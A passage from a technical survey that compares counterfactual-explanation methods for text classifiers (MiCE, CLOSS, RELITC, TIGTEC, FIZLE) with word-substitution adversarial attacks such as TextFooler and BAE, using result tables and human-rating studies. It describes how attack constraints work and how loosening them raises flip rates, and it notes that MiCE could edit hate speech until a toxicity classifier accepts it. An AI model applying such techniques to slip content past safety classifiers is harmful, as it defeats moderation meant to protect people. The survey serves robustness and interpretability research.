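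CLOSS, by contrast, can propose words based on how this particular classifier represents the text. It also needs less preparation than MiCE, because it retrains only a language-modelling head, while MiCE trains a whole editor for the task.

### Results and ablations

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three tasks, each with a classifier built on RoBERTa-large. They used 5,000 IMDB film reviews, 7,307 posts from Newsgroups (online discussions that they sorted into six topics), and 4,934 questions from RACE, the reading test in the example above. The table compares the full method with two reduced versions. Edit size is the word-level edit distance divided by the length of the original.

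| Version | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: edit size | Newsgroups: flip rate | Newsgroups: edit size | RACE: flip rate | RACE: edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MiCE | 100% | 0.173 | 99.2% | 0.261 | 91.5% | 0.331 |
| Random masking | 100% | 0.257 | 96.8% | 0.378 | 79.9% | 0.440 |
| No fine-tuning | 99.5% | 0.360 | 94.1% | 0.418 | not tested | not tested |

These figures are for editors trained on the classifier's predictions. With true labels, the flip rate on RACE rose to 94.5%, and the edits were slightly larger on all three tasks.

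An edit size of 0.173 amounts to about 35 word edits in a 200-word review. The fluency ratios were between 0.97 and 0.98, close to the ideal of 1.0. But Ross and colleagues used T5 both to write the edits and to measure their fluency, and a model tends to assign high probability to its own wording.

On IMDB, the versions have nearly the same flip rate, because a search that tries hundreds of rewrites almost always finds one that works. But random masking made the edits about 50% larger. Ross and colleagues describe this as a test of the masks used to train the editor, so it does not isolate how much the gradients help when MiCE edits a new text.

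In a test of TIGTEC, a method by Bhan and colleagues, choosing words at random changed 9.4% of the text on average. Choosing them by the classifier's attention weights changed 4.2%, and choosing them with SHAP, which estimates each word's importance from the classifier's outputs alone, changed 4.4%. Choosing words by importance therefore more than halved the amount of text changed, and SHAP did this without white-box access.

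Ross and colleagues also tested the effect on IMDB of removing the class labels from training, editing, or both. Without labels in either stage, the edit size was 0.369, about the same as with no fine-tuning. It was 0.362 with labels only in editing, 0.327 with labels only in training, and 0.173 with labels in both. Fine-tuning therefore helped mainly by teaching T5 which words go with which class, rather than by making it familiar with film reviews.

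### Cost and comparison with CLOSS

MiCE took about 15 seconds per IMDB review, and the reviews averaged about 230 tokens. In the first round, T5 writes 60 versions, 15 for each of the four shares. A later round can start from three texts, in which case T5 writes 180 versions. That round takes one forward pass through the classifier for each version, plus three backward passes for the gradients.

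Three full rounds take 420 forward passes, fewer than CLOSS averaged on short reviews with RoBERTa. The main difference in computation is that T5 also generates new text for each pass. At 15 seconds per review, the 5,000 reviews took about 21 hours, and Ross and colleagues left out the other 20,000 in the test set because of the computing time.

MiCE's edit size of 17.3% on IMDB is not directly comparable to CLOSS's 3.1%. Pope and Fern tested CLOSS only on reviews of up to 100 words, while Ross and colleagues also tested MiCE on much longer ones. CLOSS's figure is the share of tokens replaced, while MiCE's counts inserted, deleted and replaced words. CLOSS also capped its edits at 15%, and its average excludes the reviews it could not flip within that cap. MiCE could mask up to 55% of a text in each round.

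Bhan and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing MiCE and CLOSS on the same 1,000 short reviews and measuring the edits in the same way. MiCE flipped 99.6% of the predictions and changed 18.0% of the text, while CLOSS changed 2.3% of the text. CLOSS failed on too few reviews to explain this gap, so MiCE does make much larger edits, at least on short reviews.

Bhan and colleagues attribute this to T5, which can fill a gap with text of a very different length and meaning. The ranking probably contributes too, because MiCE ranks unfinished edits by target probability alone, while CLOSS subtracts the fraction of tokens changed from its score.

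### Text typical of the target class

T5 learns what to write from class labels, without access to the classifier's internals, so it may write text that is typical of the target class even if the classifier does not respond to it. In one Newsgroups post, the writer asks for advice about a trip to Chicago to see a Cubs baseball game. MiCE moved the post from the recreation class to the religious discussion class by replacing the game with a "Christian immersion". The phrase suits the new class, but the edit doesn't show whether the change of class required both words or only "Christian".

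The final check against the classifier answers part of this objection, because MiCE accepts an edit only if the prediction changes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* likewise treats this stopping rule as a link between the edits and the model. If a classifier responds only to star ratings, T5 may write "awful" and "boring", but MiCE will reject those edits until one also changes the rating. In one of Ross and colleagues' film reviews, changing the score from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to flip the prediction, although the rest of the text was still full of praise.

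However, the check applies to the edit as a whole. If T5 changes the rating and also writes "awful", the edit passes even though "awful" contributed nothing. A developer could find such words by undoing each change in turn and rerunning the classifier, which would take one forward pass per change. MiCE does not include this step.

The check also cannot reveal a weakness that T5's proposed edits never trigger. For example, a classifier might wrongly label a dull review positive when "movie" replaces "film". T5 is more likely to write "gripping" than to make that swap, and the search stops once "gripping" flips the prediction. HotFlip considers every word in the vocabulary, so it has a better chance of finding the swap.

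Training T5 on the classifier's predictions instead of true labels should bring its text closer to what the classifier responds to. But Ross and colleagues' classifier labeled 95.9% of reviews correctly, so the two sets of labels were nearly identical. On IMDB, the edit size was 0.173 with predictions and 0.185 with true labels.

If MiCE's edits contained only text typical of the target class, other classifiers should usually assign them to that class. In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) ran a separate classifier on MiCE's IMDB edits. It assigned 72.1% of them to the target class, compared with 93.4% of edits written by people. Many of MiCE's edits may therefore have been specific to the original classifier, or only just past its decision boundary. But the researchers had switched off MiCE's filter for failed edits, so some of the remaining 27.9% may not have changed the original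 classifier's prediction either.

CREST chooses the gaps with a network that learns to classify texts from a limited share of their words. It masks the words this network selects, which avoids MiCE's binary search, and a T5 model trained with labels fills the gaps. With a limit of 30% of the words, a separate classifier assigned the intended class to 75.8% of the IMDB edits. When Treviso and colleagues discarded edits that failed to flip CREST's own classifier, the figure rose to 86.4%. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same check raised it from 75.5% to 96.4%. Text written for a class therefore often fails to read as that class, but checking it against a classifier removes many of the failures.

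With a limit of 50%, the separate classifier accepted 93.2% of CREST's unfiltered IMDB edits, about as many as for human edits. But the average edit size was 0.66, so it is hard to tell which changes mattered. Such edits are more useful as extra training data, one of CREST's purposes, than as explanations of single predictions.

### Filling the gaps one at a time

*Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) introduces RELITC, which replaces MiCE's T5 editor with a label-trained BERT that has half as many parameters. RELITC keeps MiCE's binary search and uses Integrated Gradients to choose which words to mask. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

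T5 fills the gaps from left to right, whereas RELITC starts with the gap that BERT is most certain about. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here p(v) is the probability that BERT gives to token v for that gap. A gap with two possible words, at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.33. A gap whose two words each have a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, so RELITC fills it later, when more context is available. On Yelp reviews, filling gaps in this order improved the fluency ratio from 1.075 to 1.046.

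Betti and colleagues compared RELITC with MiCE on four data sets. The times are averages per text.

| Data | RELITC: flip rate | MiCE: flip rate | RELITC: edit size | MiCE: edit size | RELITC: seconds | MiCE: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 94.3% | 99.9% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Yelp sentences | 97.0% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Offensive tweets | 99.8% | 100% | 0.204 | 0.246 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
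| Sexist tweets | 78.4% | 98.3% | 0.290 | 0.540 | 0.5 | 12.1 |

RELITC made smaller edits in less time but failed more often, especially on the tweet dataset. Edit sizes are averaged over successful edits only, so RELITC's average for the tweets leaves out many of the hardest cases. RELITC flipped 97.2% of sexist predictions to non-sexist but only 75% of non-sexist predictions to sexist. Only 15% of the training tweets were sexist, so BERT had few examples of that class to learn from.

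Without fine-tuning, BERT's flip rate was 74.3% on Yelp reviews and 43.0% on the sexist tweets, while MiCE without fine-tuning flipped 99.5% of the IMDB predictions. The data and the language models differ, but search length may explain much of the gap, since RELITC tries at most 60 versions and MiCE up to 420.

Betti and colleagues also replaced Integrated Gradients with SHAP on 100 texts from each data set and got comparable results. On Yelp reviews, the edit size fell from 0.119 to 0.084. RELITC can therefore work without white-box access, though SHAP has to run the classifier many times for each text.

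The size of an edit depends on where the gaps go, so edit size can also be used to test methods that score word importance. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) trains an editor on randomly placed gaps, so that its training does not favour any one scoring method. It then measures how much of a text has to be hidden, using each method's scores, before the editor can flip the prediction. Less text should have to be hidden when the scores correctly identify the words that matter.

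### Letting the classifier choose the words

TIGTEC's masked language model does not receive a class label. TIGTEC hides one important word, takes the model's 50 most likely replacements and runs the classifier on each. It then ranks the resulting texts by:

$$p(y' \mid x') - \alpha\, d(x, x')$$

The first term is the probability of the target class, d measures how far apart the two texts are in meaning, and α is 0.3 in the experiments. If replacing "dull" with "great" gives a target probability of 0.90 at a distance of 0.20, the score is 0.84. If "fine" gives 0.55 at a distance of 0.10, its score is 0.52, so "great" ranks higher.

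This is a better answer to the objection about typical text, because each replacement ranks highly because of its effect on this classifier. It also makes training the language model less important. In Bhan and colleagues' tests, a version trained on the classifier's kind of text succeeded 94.8% of the time and changed 5.6% of the text, while a version without that training succeeded 94.6% of the time and changed 6.0%.

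Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, apply a similar idea to classifiers that take both an image and a text. Their method, CMA, hides whole lines or sentences and refills them with a masked diffusion model, a network that restores hidden parts of a text in steps. The replacements come from the training texts. CMA picks a replacement u for position l with a probability proportional to:

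$$\left(\frac{\pi_l(u)}{\pi_l^{\star}}\right)^{a}\Big[1 - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{l \leftarrow u})\Big]^{g}$$

Here π_l(u) is the diffusion model's probability for the replacement, π_l* is the highest such probability at that position, and p is the classifier's probability for the original class ŷ after the change. The setting a controls the weight of plausibility, and g controls the weight of the classifier's response.

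With both set to 1, the most plausible sentence gets a weight of 0.1 if the original class still scores 0.9. A sentence that is half as plausible but lowers that score to 0.2 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so CMA is four times as likely to choose it. CMA also uses the classifier's scores to choose positions, so it needs no gradients. Replacing whole lines suits structured records, but it cannot isolate a single word.

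Other recent methods have a general-purpose language model do the rewriting. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced ZeroCF, which scores the words of a text by their importance to a BERT classifier and lists the top ones in a prompt. The language model then rewrites the text without fixed gaps to fill. An earlier method, FIZLE, had the language model pick the important words itself. Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on news articles and found that, for 64.5% of the articles, some of the words it picked did not occur in the text. *iFlip* instead sends failed edits back to the language model with feedback from the classifier.

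The table shows how the source of the important words affected Llama's edits to the news articles.

| Source of the important words | Access to BERT | Flip rate | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself (FIZLE) | none | 93.5% | 0.61 |
| Gradients | white-box | 93.5% | 0.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | white-box | 95.5% | 0.27 |
| LIME | black-box | 97.5% | 0.39 |
| SHAP | black-box | 98.0% | 0.27 |

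Using words from BERT made the edits smaller, but the white-box scores were no better than the black-box ones. On short film reviews, the methods ranked differently by flip rate, with Integrated Gradients highest at 99.5% and SHAP lowest at 94.0%. Llama both made the edits and judged whether they had changed the class, so these flip rates do not measure how often the edits changed BERT's predictions.

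## What changes when adversarial constraints are dropped or tightened?

Unlike MiCE and CLOSS, an attack has to keep a text's true label, so its designers add constraints on the changes it may make. Removing the constraints turns the attack into a counterfactual method, and the change in its flip rate measures how much the constraints limited it. Tightening them shows how many of the attack's successes depended on loose constraints.

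### Constraints that keep the true label

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses four common constraints, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score changes, then replaces the words that changed it most, one at a time, until the prediction flips.

TextFooler requires each replacement to be close to the original word in embedding space. Ordinary embeddings often place "good" near "bad" because the two words occur in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. The new word must also be the same part of speech, and TextFooler doesn't replace stop words such as "the", "when" and "none". It then uses a network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the text before and after the swap into vectors, and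 rejects the swap if their cosine similarity is too low.

Other attacks have fewer constraints. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings of TextFooler and three other attacks. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, while BERT-Attack and BAE use words that BERT predicts for the position.

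| Attack | Source of replacements | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words | 0.5 | 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48 words from BERT | none | 0.2 |
| BAE | 50 words from BERT | none | 0.936 |

Most of these rules are of little use in a counterfactual search. The word-similarity rule prevents replacing "dull" with "gripping", and the stop-word rule prevents changing "none" to "all", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. Only the part-of-speech rule is clearly useful, because it helps keep the text grammatical.

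Counterfactuals often have to be more readable than adversarial examples. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the constraints on attacks into meaning, grammar, edit distance and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which of them apply depends on the attacker's situation. For example, people who download an illegally shared document know somebody has altered it and don't mind, as long as they can still read it.

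Attacks that misspell words ignore grammar and rely on readers to work out the intended word. The character-level version of HotFlip rejects any change that produces a word in the vocabulary, because a real word is more likely to alter the meaning. Misspellings remain useful to attackers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's preferences between long answers, reports that spelling changes hurt GPT-4o's performance more than synonym swaps did. But counterfactuals can't rely on misspellings if they have to be fluent, as Ross and colleagues require.

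### HotFlip with word-level constraints

When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip from characters to words, they required each replacement to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech. They also ruled out stop words and other forms of the original word.

HotFlip then attacked a small convolutional network trained on the film-review sentences in SST. With one or two word swaps, it could flip the predictions for only 41 test sentences, or 2% of those the network had classified correctly. One of the 41 describes "Enigma" as a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the prediction, although the sentence still condemns the film.

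Ebrahimi and colleagues give no result for the same attack without the constraints, so the 2% doesn't measure the constraints' effect. The limit of two swaps also kept the percentage down.

### Removing the constraints

Pope and Fern directly compared attacks with and without their constraints. They removed the constraints from TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack, but still limited each attack to changing at most 15% of the tokens. The original BERT-Attack was too slow to run because of how it handles words made of several tokens, so only the other three attacks have results both with and without constraints.

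| Data and classifier | Attack | Failure rate: with constraints | Failure rate: without | Perplexity: with constraints | Perplexity: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, RoBERTa | BAE | 69.4% | 16.6% | 110 | 107 |
| | PWWS | 14.6% | 12.1% | 96 | 102 |
| | TextFooler | 22.3% | 12.7% | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| IMDB, BERT | BAE | 67.5% | 25.1% | 136 | 141 |
| | PWWS | 14.0% | 11.7% | 125 | 134 |
| | TextFooler | 31.9% | 21.0% | 132 | 142 |
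| QNLI, RoBERTa | BAE | 34.6% | 6.8% | 94.4 | 104 |
| | PWWS | 22.7% | 16.0% | 95.1 | 107 |
| | TextFooler | 19.4% | 7.4% | 90.1 | 101 |
| QNLI, BERT | BAE | 33.2% | 6.0% | 175 | 178 |
| | PWWS | 14.9% | 8.7% | 184 | 201 |
| | TextFooler | 13.1% | 4.6% | 176 | 180 |

Every failure rate fell when the constraints were removed. BAE, which has the highest minimum sentence similarity, improved most, and PWWS, which has the fewest constraints to remove, improved least. PWWS and TextFooler still choose from synonyms or neighbouring words, so they search more narrowly than CLOSS. Even so, TextFooler flipped 87.3% of RoBERTa's IMDB predictions.

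Pope and Fern say the quality of the edits tended to fall, citing perplexity. Perplexity rose by 2% to 13% in 11 of the 12 comparisons and fell slightly in the other, BAE on IMDB with RoBERTa. But the edits didn't move further from the original wording overall. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, fell by 0.01 in two comparisons and stayed the same or rose in the other ten. TextFooler changed fewer tokens without its constraints in all four settings, probably because it could use more effective replacements.

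The averages also cover different texts. BAE flipped RoBERTa's prediction on about 31% of the IMDB reviews with constraints and about 83% without them. The additional reviews, which BAE couldn't flip under the constraints, may be harder to edit fluently. Some of the rise in perplexity may therefore come from the different texts rather than from dropping the constraints.

Pope and Fern also tried to flip predictions that were already wrong. If the versions with constraints skipped these inputs, the improvements of PWWS and TextFooler on QNLI with BERT would be less certain, because wrong predictions made up 9.2% of the inputs there, more than either method's improvement. On IMDB with RoBERTa, wrong predictions were too few to account for BAE's improvement of 52.8 percentage points.

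When Jin and colleagues removed only the sentence-similarity rule from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, a set of short film-review sentences, and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. The rule had a clearer effect on the wording. In a remark about computer-animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the rule was in place and with "diction" when it was removed.

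### Making the constraints stricter

The sentence-similarity rule had little effect, partly because of how TextFooler applies it. Hauser and colleagues point out that TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can add up. A cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of 28.6 degrees, so two steps of that size in the same direction would leave a similarity of only 0.54 to the original, and three would leave 0.07.

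When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. They also applied TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5 to the other attacks. On Yelp, this cut PWWS's success rate from 92.2% to 33.3%, BERT-Attack's from 93.5% to 49.5% and BAE's from 31.5% to 0.4%.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set their similarity thresholds. Raters compared an original text with its edited version and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, where 3 means "not sure". Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4, or "agree", so they set minimum similarities of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences.

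TFAdjusted is a new version of TextFooler that keeps the same search procedure but uses these thresholds and a grammar checker. TFAdjusted's edits averaged 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR. The table shows success rates against BERT, including those for versions of TFAdjusted with one rule removed. MNLI, like SNLI, is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without the word rule | Without the sentence rule |
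|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word rule. The sentence rule alone was a weak constraint, especially on IMDB, probably because changing one word hardly affects the vector of a review over 200 words long. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rates by less than two points.

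TextFooler's reported advantage over an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, also came from its looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones.

Hauser and colleagues object that the strict thresholds also exclude many swaps that people accept, so some of the lost attacks may have preserved the meaning. A threshold can separate good swaps from bad ones only as well as the similarity score does.

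Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of good attacks from ratings of single swaps. For each of the four attacks, they showed crowd workers 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 swaps in a short piece of the surrounding text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether each swap preserved the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). In context, workers rated 24% of TextFooler's swaps above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

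Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap was valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as:

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,v^i$$

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of valid swaps. When v is 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

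The formula assumes that swaps in the same text are independent. If the good swaps tend to occur together in the same texts, more attacks are valid than it predicts. In the extreme case, 24% of three-word attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. But Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is too high, because readers are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence. The ratings also depend on the instructions. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a note to explain the task.

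### Changed meanings and changed labels

Jin and colleagues' own human study was much more favourable to TextFooler. They took 100 MR sentences edited to fool an LSTM, an older type of network, and 100 SNLI examples edited to fool BERT. Two native English speakers labelled these and the originals in shuffled order. The labels for the original and edited versions agreed for 92% of the MR sentences and 85% of the SNLI examples.

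The judges also rated how similar the two versions were, with averages of 0.91 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues criticise such ratings, since people may call two sentences similar just because only a few words differ. The criticism doesn't apply to the labels, which the judges gave to each text separately.

Label agreement can be high even when edits often change the meaning. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which means something else but doesn't turn the comment into a complaint. In another review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers would probably agree that the new version is negative. If so, the new prediction is correct, and the edit is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

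The label can also change when the meaning hardly does. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct class. On tasks like SNLI, a small change in meaning can change the label. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid with a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

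The best evidence on labels comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They used nine attacks, with their original settings, to fool classifiers of film and business reviews. They then showed 378 people original and edited texts of up to 50 words. The participants gave the original label to 88.78% of the unedited texts but only 71.86% of the edited ones.

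The gap gives a rough estimate of how many true labels changed. Suppose that every text is clearly positive or negative, and that people misjudge a share e of texts whether or not they are edited. If the true label has changed for a share q of the edited texts, people will give the original label at this rate:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-q)(1-e) + q\,e$$

The second term covers texts whose true label has changed but which people misjudge. With e at 0.1122 and agreement at 0.7186, q is about 0.22, so on these assumptions roughly a fifth of the attacked texts changed their true label, making the classifier's new prediction correct. The table applies the formula to five of the attacks and adds participants' ratings of how well each preserved meaning. "Kuleshov" is another word-replacement attack.

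| Attack | People gave the original label | Estimated share of changed labels | Preserved meaning (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% | 1.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 23% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 3% | 2.09 |

PWWS and Kuleshov received the same rating for meaning, but PWWS changed the label far more often. Hauser and colleagues' estimate implies that about 96% of TextFooler attacks changed the meaning, while the estimate here is that about 4% changed the label. Counting every attack that changes the meaning as a counterfactual with a correct new prediction would therefore greatly overestimate the number of such counterfactuals.

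The estimates for BAE and BERT-Attack may be too high as well. If an edit muddles a text so much that people guess, they will give the original label about half the time, close to BAE's 55.4%. Such a text has no clear true label, so it should not count as one whose label changed.

The attacks differ partly because of the words they choose. BERT proposes words that fit the context, and an antonym can fit as well as a synonym. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists "off" among one BERT-based method's candidates to replace "on". Hauser and colleagues found that 75% of the words that BERT-Attack removed from Yelp reviews were most typical of the review's true class, but only 36% of the words it inserted were. With weak constraints, the attack often added words typical of the other class, much as MiCE does.

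TextFooler relied more on rare words. The words it removed from Yelp reviews appeared a median of 4,240 times in the training data, compared with 19 for the words it inserted. Its flips may therefore reflect how the classifier handles unfamiliar words more than how it judges sentiment.

The attacks often produced unnatural text despite their constraints. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the originals. The constraints may have helped make the text unnatural. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people edit film reviews under similar rules, and in most comparisons their edits were not significantly more natural than the automatic attacks' edits.

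In *LBA*, a newer study by Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), ten volunteers labeled texts that five synonym-based attacks had edited to fool BERT, with 50 texts per attack and data set. The volunteers gave the original label more often to long texts. They gave it to 63% to 70% of the short MR sentences and 64% to 91% of the IMDB reviews. The best attack, LBA, changed about two or three words in an average MR sentence and eight in an average IMDB review, but a long review has many other words that indicate its sentiment.

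LBA also flipped 72% of GPT-4o's predictions on MR, but it had to change 20% of the words, compared with 14% for BERT under the same query limit. The volunteers labelled only the edits against BERT, so the share of GPT-4o flips that were real errors is unknown. The larger edits make it more likely that some true labels changed.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that draws on 14 attack methods, reports a much lower rate of preserved labels. Only about 10% of the generated texts received the original label from at least four of five annotators. The label didn't necessarily change for the other 90%, because many may have been ambiguous. The four-vote rule is also strict. If each annotator independently gave the original label 72% of the time, only 57% of texts would pass.

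Models still did badly on the benchmark, which also includes examples written by people. ELECTRA's average score, for example, fell from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7. So careful filtering does not remove the problem that attacks were meant to expose.

Developers who train a classifier on attacks usually give each edited text its original label, so an edit that changes the correct label produces a mislabeled example. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the MR training data, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell slightly. Adding the 825 examples that TFAdjusted could produce raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust. Some recent tools check whether edits preserve meaning instead of assuming it. For example, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) measures this separately for each of 68 types of edit.

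### Can attack methods produce contrastive edits?

Ross and colleagues write that current attack methods "cannot be used to generate contrastive edits" because they can rely on changes that preserve meaning. Pope and Fern adapted two of their examples, PWWS and BAE, for counterfactuals. Without its constraints, BAE flipped more than 93% of predictions on QNLI. With RoBERTa, BERT-Attack failed on 6.3% of the IMDB reviews, close to CLOSS's 4.2%, but with BERT it failed on 22.2%, compared with 4.1% for CLOSS.

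The statement is therefore too strong as a claim about search methods, and also under Ross and colleagues' own definition, which requires only that the edit change the prediction to the target class. A narrower claim is more plausible: an attack that accepts only close synonyms will miss most edits that change a text's sentiment or topic, which are often the ones a developer wants to see.

Pope and Fern's experiment used only two classes, so any flip reached the target. An ordinary attack accepts any wrong class, so on tasks with more classes it would need an objective that aims for the target class, as well as looser constraints, to produce counterfactuals. The experiment doesn't test this case.

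A counterfactual method can also be turned into an adversarial attack. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could use MiCE to edit hate speech until a toxicity classifier accepts it. MiCE doesn't check whether the edited text is still hateful, so the attacker would have to add constraints like the ones Pope and Fern removed.

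## Do large language models make white-box methods unnecessary?

A developer can now use a sentence or two of plain English to ask a general-purpose language model for a counterfactual, without gradients, a trained editor or search code. But the model's edits are only guesses at what will flip the prediction unless the classifier is run on them. In the experiments so far, running the classifier and trying again helped a great deal, and adding white-box information as well helped little or not at all.

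### Prompted edits beside CLOSS and HotFlip

McAleese and Keane compared CLOSS and HotFlip with two methods in which a language model writes the counterfactuals. One was Polyjuice, the version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals. Each pair was labeled with a control code for the type of change, such as "negation". A user supplies a sentence and either chooses a code or lets Polyjuice choose one.

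The other method, FIZLE, consists only of prompts. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) introduced it in two versions. The naive version prompts a language model to make minimal changes to the text so that its label changes from one class to another. The guided version first prompts the model to identify the words that caused the label, then to change as few of those words as possible. When FIZLE is used to explain a classifier, the prompt includes the classifier's prediction instead of the true label. The language model receives no other information about the classifier.

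McAleese and Keane gave both sets of prompts to GPT-4-Turbo. Each method edited 1,000 short film reviews from SST-2 and 1,000 question-and-passage pairs from QNLI, and a BERT classifier determined whether the prediction had flipped. Similarity is one minus the normalised edit distance, so a higher figure means a smaller edit.

| Method | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
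|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |

On film reviews, GPT-4-Turbo's flip rate was 8 to 11 percentage points below that of CLOSS. On QNLI, CLOSS flipped more than twice as many predictions as the naive prompt and almost four times as many as the guided prompt, with smaller edits. The prompted edits had lower perplexity on both tasks, so they were more fluent by that measure.

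*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* predicted that the two-step prompt would work better because it gives the language model more guidance, but here it flipped fewer predictions on both tasks. Its edits were smaller, probably because the language model could change only the words it had listed, and it may not have listed the words that affected BERT's predictions.

### Why QNLI might need access to the classifier

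McAleese and Keane suggest that on tasks such as QNLI, nobody can reliably tell which words matter to the classifier without its gradients. In a made-up example of how this could happen, the classifier predicts that the passage "The museum opened in 1902" answers the question "When did the museum open?" A language model might change "1902" to "Vienna", after which any reader would say that the passage no longer answers the question.

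But if the classifier mostly checks whether the question and the passage share words, it would keep its prediction, whereas replacing "museum" with "gallery" might flip it. A language model given only the predicted label has no information that points to this replacement. This is less of a problem for film reviews because the words that show whether the reviewer liked the film usually affect the classifier too.

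Some of the best evidence that the classifier matters comes from a related task, classifying how a hypothesis relates to a premise. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B edit SNLI examples with the naive FIZLE prompt, then ran BERT and RoBERTa on the same edits. Editing the premise changed 40.2% of BERT's predictions and 75.9% of RoBERTa's. Editing the hypothesis changed 53.4% and 82.1%, respectively. Many of the edits that failed to change BERT's prediction therefore changed RoBERTa's.

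This supports the view that an editor needs information about the particular classifier, but that information doesn't have to be a gradient. TextFooler, a black-box attack, flipped more than 92% of QNLI predictions once Pope and Fern removed its constraints.

CLOSS used little white-box information in McAleese and Keane's comparison. They ran the variant without latent optimisation or a retrained language-modelling head, so gradients only helped it choose which positions to edit. It could still run the classifier hundreds of times per text, while each FIZLE prompt produced one edit with no chance to correct it. The gap on QNLI therefore reflects CLOSS's ability to test many edits at least as much as its white-box access.

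### Sending failed edits back

Wang and colleagues' method, iFlip, gives the language model further chances. The model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label is the target class, iFlip stops. Otherwise the language model tries again, up to five times:

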